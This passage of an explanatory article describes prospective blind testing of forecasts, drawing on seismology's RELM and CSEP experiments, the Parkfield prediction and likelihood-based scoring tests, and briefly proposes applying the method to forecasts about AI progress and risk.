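# Prospective blind testing of forecasts about AI progress and risk

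## Why forecasts must be tested on events that have not yet happened

Prospective blind testing measures how good a forecasting method is. Forecasters state their probabilities before the events, an independent body stores them so that nobody can alter them, and people other than the forecasters later score them against a record that everyone accepted beforehand. Seismologists have run such tests since January 2006, first in RELM, a five-year California experiment, and then through CSEP, an international network of testing centres.

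Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover, for example, the year a system will reach a given ability, the number of serious accidents AI will cause, or the chance of a catastrophe. Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, but it is hard to tell which forecasters to trust. Seismologists had a similar problem for decades, because the events were rare, theories competed, and each expert could point to some past success. They no longer accept past successes as sufficient evidence, for reasons that are mostly not specific to earthquakes.

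### Forecasts, predictions and skill

*Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, 2011) strictly separates "forecast" from "prediction", though the two words mean much the same in everyday English. Italy's civil protection department appointed the commission after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. In the commission's usage, a prediction states outright that an earthquake of a certain size will, or will not, occur in a certain region and period. A forecast gives the probability that one will occur, or the expected number of earthquakes, e.g., 2.4 of magnitude 5 or more in a district over five years.

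Anyone can turn a forecast into a prediction by raising an alarm whenever the probability passes some threshold. The commission advises against relying on this because the alarm always contains less information than the probability. When the probability is always low, as it is for large earthquakes over short periods, any threshold will lead to either frequent false alarms or frequent missed events.

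A single outcome can show that a yes-or-no prediction was wrong, but not that a forecast of 30% was, so judging forecasts requires many of them and some agreed measures. Calibration, which the commission calls "reliability", is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says 20% on fifty occasions, the event should happen on about ten of them. A reference forecast is a simple forecast, such as the long-run average rate, that a serious method ought to beat. Skill is how much better the method scores than the reference.

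It is easy to make forecasts that are well calibrated but show no skill. The commission gives the example of a forecast that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy within a year. This will almost certainly come true, but anyone with a list of past Italian earthquakes would have been equally confident. The choice of reference forecast also matters. Almost any method looks skilful when compared with a naive one, such as a forecast that scatters earthquakes at random over the map even though they are known to cluster.

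### Four kinds of test

In a hypothetical case, a hydrologist has developed a rule that turns rainfall and soil measurements into a monthly probability that a river will flood a town. She has records of the river from 2005 to 2024.

In a **retrospective test**, she applies the rule to those twenty years and compares its probabilities with the floods that occurred. She built the rule from the same years, so a good fit shows mainly that she has described them well. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, regard this kind of test as a sanity check. It is still worth doing, because a rule that doesn't fit the data it was built from can be rejected without further testing.

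In a **pseudo-prospective test**, the hydrologist computes the rule's probability for each month from January 2015 to December 2024, using only what the instruments had recorded before that month. This is much stricter, but she lived through those ten years. She put snow depth into the rule because she remembers that the flood of 2019 followed a sudden thaw.

A **prospective test** removes the problem. At the end of 2026 she fixes a probability of flooding for every month from 2027 to 2031, and then she waits. She still has some discretion in judging the outcomes. If water stands in two streets for an afternoon in February 2028, she has to decide whether that was a flood, knowing that she had given that month a 60% chance of one.

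To make the test a **blind test**, she deposits the probabilities with an outside office before 2027 begins. She and the office agree that "flood" means a reading above four metres at the bridge gauge, as the water authority publishes it. They also agree on what happens if the gauge breaks and on the scoring formula, which the office applies. Neither side can change the forecasts, the definition or the score afterwards. The commission calls the equivalent arrangement in CSEP "truly blind". There, modellers cannot change their models once an experiment has begun and take no part in the statistical tests.

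### How the outcome gets into the model

A model can be fitted to its test data without anyone cheating, as in the flood example. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018) warn in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* that modellers may build features of the test data into a model "consciously or unconsciously", and doing so unconsciously is harder to police. A modeller makes dozens of small decisions, such as where the record should start, which measurements to include, how large an event must be to count, which odd case to set aside, and when to stop improving the model. Each may be defensible on its own, but she makes them knowing, or half-knowing, whether each will improve or worsen the fit.

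Suppose the hydrologist tries twenty measurements that have no real connection with floods and keeps any that pass the usual 5% significance test. If the twenty are independent, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Holding back the years from 2015 onwards does not protect her if she looks at the results for those years, drops the measurements that did badly and runs the test again, because she is then fitting to the held-back years too. The same selection can happen across a whole profession. If twenty groups each try one measurement and only the lucky group publishes, readers see its honestly reported success but not the other groups' failures.

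### The Parkfield prediction

The best-known registered prediction in seismology concerned Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 21.9 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) proposed that plate motion loads this stretch of fault at a constant rate, and that the fault gives way when the stress reaches a fixed limit. In their model, an earthquake may come early if something triggers it, but it cannot come late.

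The 1934 earthquake came about a decade earlier than the pattern implied. Bakun and Lindh, both at the US Geological Survey (USGS), treated it as a triggered event and left it out of the calculation. A straight line through the other five dates gave January 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either way, and they wrote that the next earthquake was "expected to occur before 1993".

Under the definitions above, this was a forecast, although many seismologists have called it a prediction. Its probability is usually given as 95%. In an April 1985 press release, *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement*, the USGS put the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 between 1985 and 1993 at "over 90 percent". In an endnote, Bakun and Lindh described the significance of their 95% interval as "extremely limited" because it came from so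 few events. They also reported another analysis there, which gave a probability of 67% by the spring of 1993, compared with 31% if earthquakes arrived at random at the average rate.

State and federal review panels endorsed the work. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) had never approved an earthquake prediction before. The USGS and the state of California then installed many instruments in the area. In October 1992 a magnitude 4.5 shock triggered the highest alert, which corresponded to a 37% chance that the expected earthquake would follow within 72 hours. The expected earthquake did not occur in that time.

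The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years late. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that it stayed within the expected section of the fault. It had no magnitude 5 foreshock like those in 1934 and 1966, and the instruments detected no other significant warning signal. The rupture also ran in the opposite direction to those of 1922, 1934 and 1966, according to the California monitoring network CISN.

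Critics had found faults in the reasoning well before 2004. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected to the omission of 1934 and argued that even if the earthquake arrived soon, less contrived hypotheses would explain it better. As the forecast window closed, the Los Angeles Times (1993) quoted Steven Ward of the University of California, Santa Cruz, as saying that sequences of fewer than about ten events tend to look more periodic than they are, and putting the proper probability at 32%. Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, raised the possibility that the regularity came from preferential selection, since in a large enough catalogue some stretch of fault will look regular by chance. These are all versions of the hydrologist's problem, because the forecasters already knew the earthquake dates when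 they chose the place, the model and the exception for 1934.

The NEPEC Working Group gave a milder official verdict in *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, 1993 and Beyond* (1993). It judged the model too simple and said that the original calculation should have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong. But it called it a misconception that the experiment had "failed", and cited new estimates of about a 10% chance of an earthquake each year. This was a fair defence of the experiment, though not of the forecast, since one purpose of the instruments was to record the next earthquake in detail, and they did so in 2004.

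### What one event can show

The miss was only weak evidence against the method. Jackson (1996), in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, pointed out that even a hit would have proved little, because random timing at the average rate gives a 37% chance of a Parkfield earthquake in any ten years. For the forecast window, the Parkfield model gave a 67% chance of an earthquake (see the endnote), compared with 31% for random timing. An earthquake inside the window would have multiplied the odds in favour of the model by 0.67/0.31, or about 2.2. The absence of one divided them by 0.69/0.33, or about 2.1. A reader who started out undecided would therefore end at roughly two to one for or against the model.

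If the forecast probability is 95% instead of 67%, the miss counts almost 14 to 1 against the model. The lack of an earthquake in the forecast window was therefore strong evidence against the headline figure, but very weak evidence against the underlying idea that Parkfield earthquakes are fairly regular. Nobody had specified in advance which of the two was being tested. Jackson observed that most of the scientists involved responded by modifying the parameters and keeping the theory. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, added that the modified versions are harder to falsify because they have more adjustable parts.

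The later estimate of 10% a year is also hard to test with one earthquake. The probability of no earthquake for nearly twelve years from the start of 1993 is about 29% at that rate and about 59% at the old average rate, so the date of the 2004 earthquake barely distinguishes between them. Testing more faults would help. If the 67% were right, results from ten independent faults with windows like Parkfield's would typically shift the odds in its favour by about 15 to 1. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting could list only three such experiments from that period, at Parkfield, in the Tokai region of Japan and in Turkey's Mudurnu Valley. All three windows passed without the expected earthquake, which is stronger evidence than Parkfield alone but still a small sample.

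Another weakness was that the predicted event, as Jackson wrote, "was never rigorously defined". For contrast, he composed a testable prediction of an earthquake of moment magnitude 6.0 or more, less than 20 km deep, inside a stated box of latitude and longitude, between midnight Greenwich time on 1 January 1996 and the same moment a year later. One named catalogue would supply the magnitude and another the position, each in its latest version as of 1 July 1997. People would be unlikely to dispute the outcome. However, the box covers all of California, and random timing alone would give the prediction a 78% chance of success, so even a precisely defined prediction needs to be compared with a reference forecast.

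### Why peer review did not settle the disputes

The Parkfield earthquake forecast had passed review by a leading journal and two expert councils. Reviewers can judge whether an argument is sound on the available evidence, but they cannot see the future events that would test it. In the late 1980s, an international sub-commission began peer-reviewing proposed warning signs of earthquakes. By 1994, according to the commission, it had considered 40 nominations, rejected 31, left four undecided and placed five on a preliminary list. Two of those five were each based on a single observation. Critical reviews over the following years concluded that none of the proposed signs could be used to predict earthquakes reliably.

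Researchers argued in print over VAN, a Greek method of predicting earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground, without resolving the dispute. Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*, found the assessment inconclusive because evaluators had to decide subjectively what the hypothesis was, and different decisions led to widely different conclusions. Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical Tests of VAN Earthquake Predictions*, listed the open questions, including which earthquakes counted as successes and whether the proponents had adjusted the rules afterwards to fit the data. Further review could not have answered these questions, because the answers depended on commitments that nobody had written down at the time.

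Jordan (2006), in *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick*, attributed the difficulty of evaluating earthquake prediction methods to poor experimental infrastructure and a lack of testing standards. Journal articles seldom contain enough detail for an outsider to rerun a method. Researchers keep improving their procedures, so the method under evaluation is no longer the one they published. Few groups have the money, expertise or incentive to run a test for many years, and when the data are loosely specified, people can dispute whether an earthquake satisfied the prediction. Jordan proposed the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) to address these problems.

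### From earthquakes to AI

The procedure can be applied to AI with two substitutions. An AI outcome record takes the place of the earthquake catalogue, which is the list of times, places and magnitudes that a monitoring network publishes. The outcome record is an agreed, independent source for facts such as the score that a system had reached on a given test by a given date, or the accidents that occurred in a given year. An AI forecaster takes the place of the seismicity model, which uses past earthquakes to calculate the expected numbers of future ones. The forecaster can be any person, panel, fitted trend or computer program that issues forecasts about AI.

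AI forecasts differ from earthquake forecasts mainly in that people's reactions to them can change whether the predicted event happens. If forecasters announce a high probability of a serious AI accident and companies add safeguards in response, the accident may never happen, and the outcome record will look the same as if the forecasters had been wrong from the start.

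## How seismology's testing centres work

The Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC) and the USGS set up the RELM working group in 2000 to improve the forecasts behind California's seismic hazard estimates. Its members disagreed about how to make such forecasts. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) reports that the group encouraged them to submit differing models rather than negotiate a single consensus model, in the hope that competition would prove more useful. Comparing the models required a common format, a common record of earthquakes, and scoring that no competitor controlled. CSEP later automated RELM's rules and applied them in other countries.

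### The table of expected numbers

RELM's testing region covers California and a margin of about one degree around it, to include any earthquake that could shake the state. A grid divides the region into 7,682 cells of 0.1° latitude by 0.1° longitude, or about 11 km by 9 km. Each cell has 41 magnitude bins. The first 40 are each 0.1 wide and run from 4.95 to 8.95, and the last covers everything from 8.95 upwards. Only earthquakes less than 30 km deep count.

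A five-year forecast is a table of 314,962 bins, and the modeller enters an expected number of earthquakes in each. Most entries are tiny. A forecast of 20 earthquakes for the whole region averages about 0.00006 per bin. Adding up any group of bins, such as those above magnitude 5.95 around Los Angeles, gives the model's forecast for that group.

The common format excludes some kinds of forecast. RELM did not accept alarms, or forecasts that a particular fault would rupture, because it had no method for scoring them. Fault forecasts are still hard to test. According to Schorlemmer and colleagues, testers would have to match each real rupture to one of the hypothetical ruptures in a model, and no agreed independent source consistently reports how far real ruptures extend.

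The aftershocks of one large earthquake could supply most of the events in a five-year test, so RELM ran one competition for all earthquakes and another for mainshocks only. For the mainshock competition, the testers removed aftershocks from the record with an algorithm and settings that everyone had agreed on beforehand. But Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010) point out in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* that what counts as an aftershock depends on the model one uses, and that nobody can apply the label until later. The participants in CSEP's Italian experiment chose to forecast all earthquakes.

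### Zero degrees of freedom

Modellers had to submit their forecasts before the five-year test began on 1 January 2006. Schorlemmer and colleagues describe the standard as specifying the test "with zero degrees of freedom", meaning that no one has any choices left to make after seeing the earthquakes, such as whether a shock just outside a cell was close enough to count. The participants agree on the region, the bins, the input data, the source of the observations and the scoring formulas before the experiment starts.

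RELM also applied the rule to honest corrections. One group discovered that its forecasts were wrong at some locations and submitted a corrected version on 12 November 2006. The testers left the faulty version in the original competition and opened a second competition, which compared the corrected version with its rivals only on earthquakes after that date.

The testers check forecasts for California against the catalogue of the Advanced National Seismic System (ANSS), which combines readings from US monitoring networks. They use the catalogue's magnitudes without adjustment. Because networks revise their catalogues, the testing centre keeps a copy of the data, forecasts and system configuration used in each test, so that anyone can rerun the test later and get the same result.

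Modellers can misunderstand the rules of a test even when every choice is fixed in advance. The Italian experiment counts earthquakes of local magnitude 4.95 or more, but Werner and colleagues found that the modellers behind six of the twelve forecasts they examined had calibrated them on a different scale, moment magnitude. By the conversion formula in their paper, local magnitude 4.95 corresponds to moment magnitude 5.17. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, so this error alone inflates the expected number by about 60%. The six forecasts did predict too many earthquakes when Werner and colleagues checked them against past earthquakes. A forecast that fails for this reason does not test the modeller's hypothesis.

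### Tables for five years, code for one day

A five-year RELM forecast is fixed for the whole test, so modellers can submit all of it in one table. A daily forecast has to account for the previous day's earthquakes, so nobody can write its table in advance. If modellers submitted a new table each morning, they could adjust their method whenever it performed poorly, without outsiders being able to tell. CSEP therefore asked them to submit the program that produces the forecasts.

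*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in California. Engineers first installed a new program on a development machine and checked that it reproduced forecasts the modellers had generated elsewhere. They then moved it to an identical certification machine, where automated tests checked for weeks or months that it turned sample inputs into the outputs the modellers had specified, apart from rounding errors. After passing these tests, it went onto a third machine, which produced the real forecasts. At midnight Greenwich time each day, the system gave each program the earthquake catalogue up to that moment and stored its forecast for the next 24 hours. The programs took in new earthquakes, but their parameters stayed fixed throughout. Most of these forecasts started at magnitude 3.95,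 so each day's table had 391,782 bins.

Installed code also lets testers work out what a model would have forecast for a past year, such as 1990. Werner and colleagues could run their checks on past earthquakes only for models whose forecasts do not depend on the date, because for the others they had the submitted tables but not the software.

Schorlemmer and colleagues call forecasts from installed software "internal", and note that the model then does not change during evaluation. They also wanted CSEP to evaluate external forecasts, such as those that government agencies issue from their own systems. These seldom fit the standard grid, so testers would have to convert CSEP's forecasts to the agency's format or design a separate experiment. Transferring forecasts automatically and logging model versions would help, but Schorlemmer and colleagues concede that undocumented forecasts could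 still be biased.

### Testing the number of earthquakes

Suppose that a table adds up to 20 earthquakes and 31 occur. CSEP's number test starts from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of n events when the expected number is λ, provided that events arrive independently:

P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

If a forecast expects 20 earthquakes (λ = 20), the probability of 31 or more is 0.0135. The test is two-sided, so a forecast fails if the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the probability of a count at least as low, is below 2.5%. A forecast of 20 therefore passes if 12 to 29 earthquakes occur and fails if 31 do.

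This verdict assumes that earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. That assumption is doubtful because earthquakes set off other earthquakes. Werner and colleagues divided the Italian record from 1907 to 2006 into 20 five-year periods and found a mean of 8.55 earthquakes but a variance of 23.73. Four of the 20 counts fell outside the 95% range, compared with an expected one, so even a forecaster who knew the true long-run average would fail this test too often.

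The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter and so allows a larger spread:

P(n) = Γ(τ + n) / (Γ(τ) n!) × ν^τ (1 − ν)ⁿ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The mean is τ(1 − ν)/ν, and the variance is the mean divided by ν. If the variance is three times the mean, close to the Italian ratio, a forecast of 20 has ν = 1/3 and τ = 10. The chance of 31 or more earthquakes is then 9.7%, so the forecast that failed before passes.

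The choice between the Poisson and negative binomial tests can decide the result of a whole experiment. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) applied both to 21 daily models. Two passed the Poisson test and 20 passed the negative binomial test. The negative binomial test is more realistic, but its wider spread also makes it easier to pass. That extra spread comes from the historical catalogue, since the models supply only expected numbers, and the test was not among RELM's original rules. CSEP fixed its forecasts more firmly than its tests, and has replaced some tests as their defects became clear. This departs from a strict definition of blind testing, though researchers can limit the damage by reporting the old result beside the new one, as Bayona and colleagues do.

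### Testing where and how large

A forecast can get the total right and still put the earthquakes in the wrong places. The likelihood test takes account of every bin. For a bin with expected number λ and observed count n, the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the Poisson probability:

ln P(n) = n ln λ − λ − ln n!

A bin with a forecast of 0.02 contributes −0.02 if no earthquake occurs there and −3.93 if one does. The software adds up the contributions from all the bins to get L, which is higher when the earthquakes fall where the forecast was high.

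L has no natural pass mark, so the software simulates thousands of catalogues that could occur if the forecast were right and calculates L for each one. The forecast fails if fewer than 5% of the simulated catalogues have a lower L than the real catalogue. In the original version of the test, a forecast cannot fail because L is unusually high.

The likelihood test turned out to be too easy to pass for forecasts that greatly overpredict the number of earthquakes. The more earthquakes a forecast predicts, the lower its imaginary catalogues score, and the lower the score the real catalogue needs to pass. A conditional version fixes this by generating only catalogues with the observed number of earthquakes. When Werner and colleagues ran both versions on Italian earthquakes from 1998 to 2002, one of the twelve forecasts failed the original test and four failed the conditional one.

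Two further tests find the source of a failure. For the location test, the software adds up the magnitude bins within each cell and rescales the forecast to the observed total, in the example by 31/20. It then compares real and imaginary catalogues as before. Because of the rescaling, a forecast that failed the number test can still pass the location test. The magnitude test works the same way, except that the software adds up the cells within each magnitude bin.

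Bayona and colleagues used a variant of the location test that reduces the influence of clustering. It records only whether each cell had any earthquakes, so ten aftershocks in one cell count once. Under the Poisson assumption, a cell with λ expected earthquakes has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−λ).

Likelihood scores penalize overconfidence heavily. Two of the Italian forecasts put only about 10⁻⁸ earthquakes in each quiet cell, compared with about 10⁻³ for a uniform map. When a magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck one of those cells, north of Sicily, their log-likelihoods fell by about ln(10⁵), or 11.5, relative to the uniform map's. The other earthquakes of 1998 to 2002 did not offset this, and both forecasts failed the location test. Another forecast gave earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 a rate of zero in a part of western Sicily where one of magnitude 6.39 killed several hundred people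 in 1968, so its score for that decade was minus infinity.

Passing a consistency test is weaker evidence than failing one. When few earthquakes occur, almost any sensible forecast will pass. The magnitude test rejected none of the Italian forecasts over five or ten years, mainly because nearly all the modellers had assumed similar magnitude distributions. Passing also doesn't show how skilful a forecast is, because measuring skill requires comparing forecasts directly with each other.

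### Comparing two forecasts

Information gain is the difference between two forecasts' log-likelihoods, divided by the number of earthquakes, N. The factorials cancel, which leaves

I(A, B) = (1/N) Σ ln(λ_A / λ_B) − (Λ_A − Λ_B)/N

The sum runs over the earthquakes, where λ_A and λ_B are the numbers forecast by A and B for the bin in which each earthquake struck. Λ_A and Λ_B are the forecast totals for the whole region. The second term prevents a modeller from winning by raising every number. If B's total matches the number of earthquakes observed and A doubles every number in B, A gains ln 2, or about 0.69, per earthquake from the first term but loses 1 from the second, so its score is about 0.31 per earthquake lower than B's.

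An information gain of 0.4 means that the likelihood under A is higher by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, for each earthquake. This could be luck, so CSEP applies a paired t-test:

t = I / (s / √N)

where s is the standard deviation of the N values of ln(λ_A / λ_B). It is a paired test because both forecasts face the same earthquakes. If s is 1 and there are 31 earthquakes, a gain of 0.4 gives t = 2.2, just above the 2.04 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 12 earthquakes the same gain gives t = 1.4, which is well short. The formula treats the log ratios as independent and roughly normal, and neither is safe when earthquakes cluster. Bayona and colleagues measured the gain per active cell instead, again counting a cluster within a cell once, and paired the two forecasts' scores day by day.

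Werner and colleagues imagined a perfect forecast, with exactly one expected earthquake in each bin where one occurred. For the ten Italian earthquakes of 1998 to 2002, its log-likelihood would have been about −10, compared with about −100 for a typical real forecast. The difference is 9 per earthquake, or a factor of roughly 8,000 in likelihood. The researchers thought the real forecasts contained enough information for testing hypotheses, which is CSEP's main purpose, but these forecasts are very far from prediction.

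### From one experiment to a network

The W. M. Keck Foundation paid for the start of CSEP, which began work in California in 2007 and took over the RELM forecasts. Centres in New Zealand, Japan and Europe followed. Schorlemmer and colleagues reported an early count of more than 100 models at centres in Los Angeles, Wellington, Tokyo and Zurich, and wrote that the four centres were testing over 400 models and model versions by 2018. Many of these were closely related. For example, two of the Californian daily models differed only in how finely they smoothed the map of past earthquakes.

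After the Keck grant, CSEP in California depended on SCEC's agreements with the National Science Foundation and the USGS. SCEC's page *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP)* also lists the US Department of Homeland Security as a supporter. Research grants generally last a few years, but an experiment may need a decade of earthquakes.

The original centres were also hard for outsiders to use. In *floatCSEP*, Iturrieta, Savran and colleagues (2026) describe the centres' software as centralised and rigid, with the data tied to local hardware, so that independent researchers often needed advanced technical skills to reproduce an experiment. In September 2022 CSEP released pyCSEP, a free Python toolkit that contains the tests. It could score forecasts but not run an experiment. The newer floatCSEP program does both. The user defines the region, catalogue, models and tests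 in a short configuration file, and the program fetches the data, runs each model in a sealed software environment, scores the results and writes a report. A separate command repeats an old experiment and compares the new results with the stored ones.

Open software makes an experiment easier to repeat but doesn't by itself make it blind. A modeller who runs floatCSEP privately can still try ten versions of a model and publish only the best. Modellers can do the same with the archive of daily Californian forecasts that Serafini and colleagues have put online as a benchmark for new models. Even if users follow their warning to train only on earthquakes from before 2008, the test is still pseudo-prospective.

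### What went wrong in operation

Between August 2007 and August 2018, the Californian centre produced 51,625 daily forecasts from 27 models. When the system could not reach the earthquake catalogue or a program crashed, staff could often rerun the forecast later using only the data available at the original forecast time, which kept the test prospective. But system failures left some forecasts "irretrievably lost", especially after 2016, as Bayona and colleagues report in the supplementary material to *Select earthquake forecasting models*.

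The losses were small. Serafini and colleagues list the missing days for 25 models. The worst-affected model lost 23 days out of about 2,100, and some lost none. Still, a missing day could matter a great deal if it fell just after a large earthquake, when daily models have the most to contribute.

Serafini and colleagues also found five dates for which the archive held two different forecasts from the same model. They compared each pair with the forecasts for neighbouring days and kept the more recent one if neither looked clearly right. This was reasonable, and five dates can hardly affect the overall results, but the system was meant to prevent this kind of later judgement.

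Because of software licensing, the centre withdrew STEP at the end of January 2013. This aftershock model, written in the commercial language MATLAB, had produced forecasts since August 2007. A Java version had been running since September 2010, but it covers a smaller region, so researchers cannot simply join the two records.

The most instructive failure was a program called KJ-SMOOTHING-V1, which ran without interruption for most of its time at the centre. From October 2012, it issued forecasts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above. Bayona and colleagues calculated from the stored files that its rate was about 1.6 × 10⁻³ earthquakes per square kilometre per day, more than 4,000 times the model's published rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. The cause is not yet clear, and they call for a technical review of the code. The centre's acceptance tests checked that a program reproduced the outputs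 its developers had supplied, so a program could pass with wrong numbers if the supplied outputs contained the same mistake. Comparing the forecasts with the long-run average would have revealed the error on the first day.

### Centres and experiments in 2026

SCEC's page describes centres in California, New Zealand, Japan, China and Europe with 442 models "under current evaluation", but the text is years old. The Californian centre's daily forecasts stopped in August 2018. Only the archive remains, and Bayona and colleagues published their full evaluation of it in August 2026.

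China has the most clearly active centre. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Operation and Prospect of China CSEP Test Center* that the Institute of Earthquake Forecasting in Beijing finished setting it up at the end of 2023, and that CSEP accepted it in 2024. It has ten forecasting modules, and its results feed into China's annual earthquake consultation. For network security reasons, it is not open to users worldwide, which limits outside checking. The institute plans a second version that would be open to them.

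New experiments in Europe were still in preparation when last reported. *European Forecast Testing Center*, a page from the European earthquake hazard and risk network EFEHR, describes the service as in progress, with experiments for Italy, Switzerland and Europe as a whole being set up on floatCSEP. The Italian experiment is the country's second. RISE's *Earthquake Forecast Testing Experiment for Italy* describes it as a joint project of CSEP and RISE, a European research group.

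The status of the centres in New Zealand and Japan is less certain. Werner, Bayona and Maechling (2024), in *Workshop Report*, listed continuing CSEP activities in California, China, Italy and New Zealand, but not Japan. The California activities consisted largely of evaluating old forecasts, so a centre on the list is not necessarily issuing new ones. Iturrieta and colleagues say that the CSEP community plans to run its new official experiments on floatCSEP, so the experiments would no longer be tied to a particular centre's machines.

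## What the long-term earthquake experiments found

During RELM's five-year test, from January 2006 to January 2011, 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more struck the Californian testing region. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the HKJ forecast performed best, whether or not aftershocks were counted. Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson had made it by smoothing the locations of past small earthquakes.

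Zechar and colleagues count 17 forecasts, while other papers count 19. *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*, by Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, lists the entries and shows why. The 19 include two corrected forecasts that one group submitted in November 2006, one for mainshocks and one for all earthquakes. Counting each corrected forecast and its original as one gives 17. These 17 came from only eight teams. Kagan and Jackson belonged to three of the teams, and Ward alone supplied six forecasts, so a ranking of the 17 compares far fewer than 17 independent ideas.

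### What the rival forecasts used

Each forecast was based on a theory about what best predicts future earthquakes. The table compares six forecasts on all earthquakes, including aftershocks. The expected numbers are double those Schorlemmer and colleagues list, because their paper covered only the first half of the test. The last two columns give each forecast's information gain per earthquake relative to HKJ, so a negative number means HKJ did better.

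| Forecast | Main data | Expected earthquakes, 2006–2010 | Gain over HKJ, 2006–2010 | Gain over HKJ, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HKJ | Earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981 | 35 | – | – |
| Fluctuation (PI) | Places where earthquake activity has varied strongly | 29 | −0.31 | −3.38 |
| Strain (southern California only) | Measured deformation of the ground | 15 | −0.53 | −0.29 |
| Plate motion | Ground movement, faults and plate tectonics | 56 | −0.70 | −1.62 |
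| Large earthquakes since 1800 (southern California only) | Locations and rupture lengths | 16 | −1.04 | −0.33 |
| Large earthquakes since 1932 | Average rates in wide cells | 75 | −1.64 | −2.95 |

In the first five years, HKJ's likelihood per earthquake was higher than its rivals' by factors of between 1.4 (e^0.31) and 5.2 (e^1.64).

HKJ's main advantage was that it used more data. A region typically has roughly a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more for each one of magnitude 5 or more, so twenty-five years of small earthquakes give a much more detailed map than two centuries of large ones. That map is useful for forecasting large earthquakes only if they strike where small ones do, and *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues, 2009) showed that on average they do. HKJ's smoothing also varied with the local density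 of earthquakes, and the forecast allowed for areas where the instruments miss small ones. In contrast, the forecast from large earthquakes since 1932 averaged its rates over cells of 3° by 3°, each thirty times as wide as a cell of the RELM grid.

*Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) scored seven forecasts on the 22 grid cells where the 31 earthquakes struck. PI gave the highest probability of any forecast in eight of these cells, and HKJ in four. But HKJ had the highest average probability, 2.8%, about ten times what a random forecast would give, and the best log-likelihood, −114 compared with −123 for PI. Holliday, one of PI's developers, co-wrote the paper.

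The disagreement comes from a few bad misses. PI gave 3.3% to 16 of the 22 cells but only about 0.02% or less to four others. Calculated from the published probabilities, PI's log-likelihood was about 12 units lower than HKJ's on those four cells and about 3 units higher on the other 18. Counting the cells each forecast "won" ignores the size of these differences. Someone deciding where to strengthen buildings would probably care about the four misses, because PI had marked those places as almost safe.

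### The second five years and the official hazard models

Strader and colleagues tested the unchanged RELM forecasts against earthquakes from 2011 to 2015. California had only 12 mainshocks in that period, compared with a long-run average of about 21 in five years, and eleven of the RELM forecasts were too high. HKJ, which forecast 21, failed the number test but passed the location test.

They also included two official models that the US Geological Survey uses to assess seismic hazard in California, the second Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF2) and the model of the National Seismic Hazard Mapping Project (NSHMP). Both rely mainly on faults and ground deformation, and experts chose how to weight the components. In UCERF2, the probability of an earthquake on some faults also depends on how long ago the last one occurred. This refinement did not improve the forecast in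 any period, and UCERF2 scored slightly below NSHMP.

Both official models passed every consistency test in both five-year periods, a better record than HKJ's. However, when Strader and colleagues tested the models against the 179 mainshocks of 1967 to 2006, both official models forecast too few earthquakes and failed the location test, while HKJ passed the number and location tests. The official models' low totals had fit the five-year periods because those years were quiet. Part of the shortfall may come from their developers' method of removing aftershocks, which tends to discard more earthquakes than RELM's.

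HKJ significantly outperformed UCERF2 over 2006–2010, 2006–2015 and 1967–2006, but not over 2011–2015. These results should not count equally. The forty-year comparison is retrospective for both models and includes years used to build HKJ. For 2006–2010, HKJ was already fixed, while developers were still working on the official models in 2008, so HKJ did better despite a disadvantage. Only 2011–2015 was prospective for both models, and its 12 earthquakes were too few to show which was better.

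### Hybrids that worked only on past earthquakes

HKJ contains no direct information about faults or ground deformation, so combining it with forecasts that do seemed promising. Rhoades, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2014), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models II*, built hybrids by multiplying HKJ's expected number in each bin by a factor that depends on a second forecast:

λ_hybrid = λ_HKJ × exp(a + b [ln(1 + λ₂)]^c)

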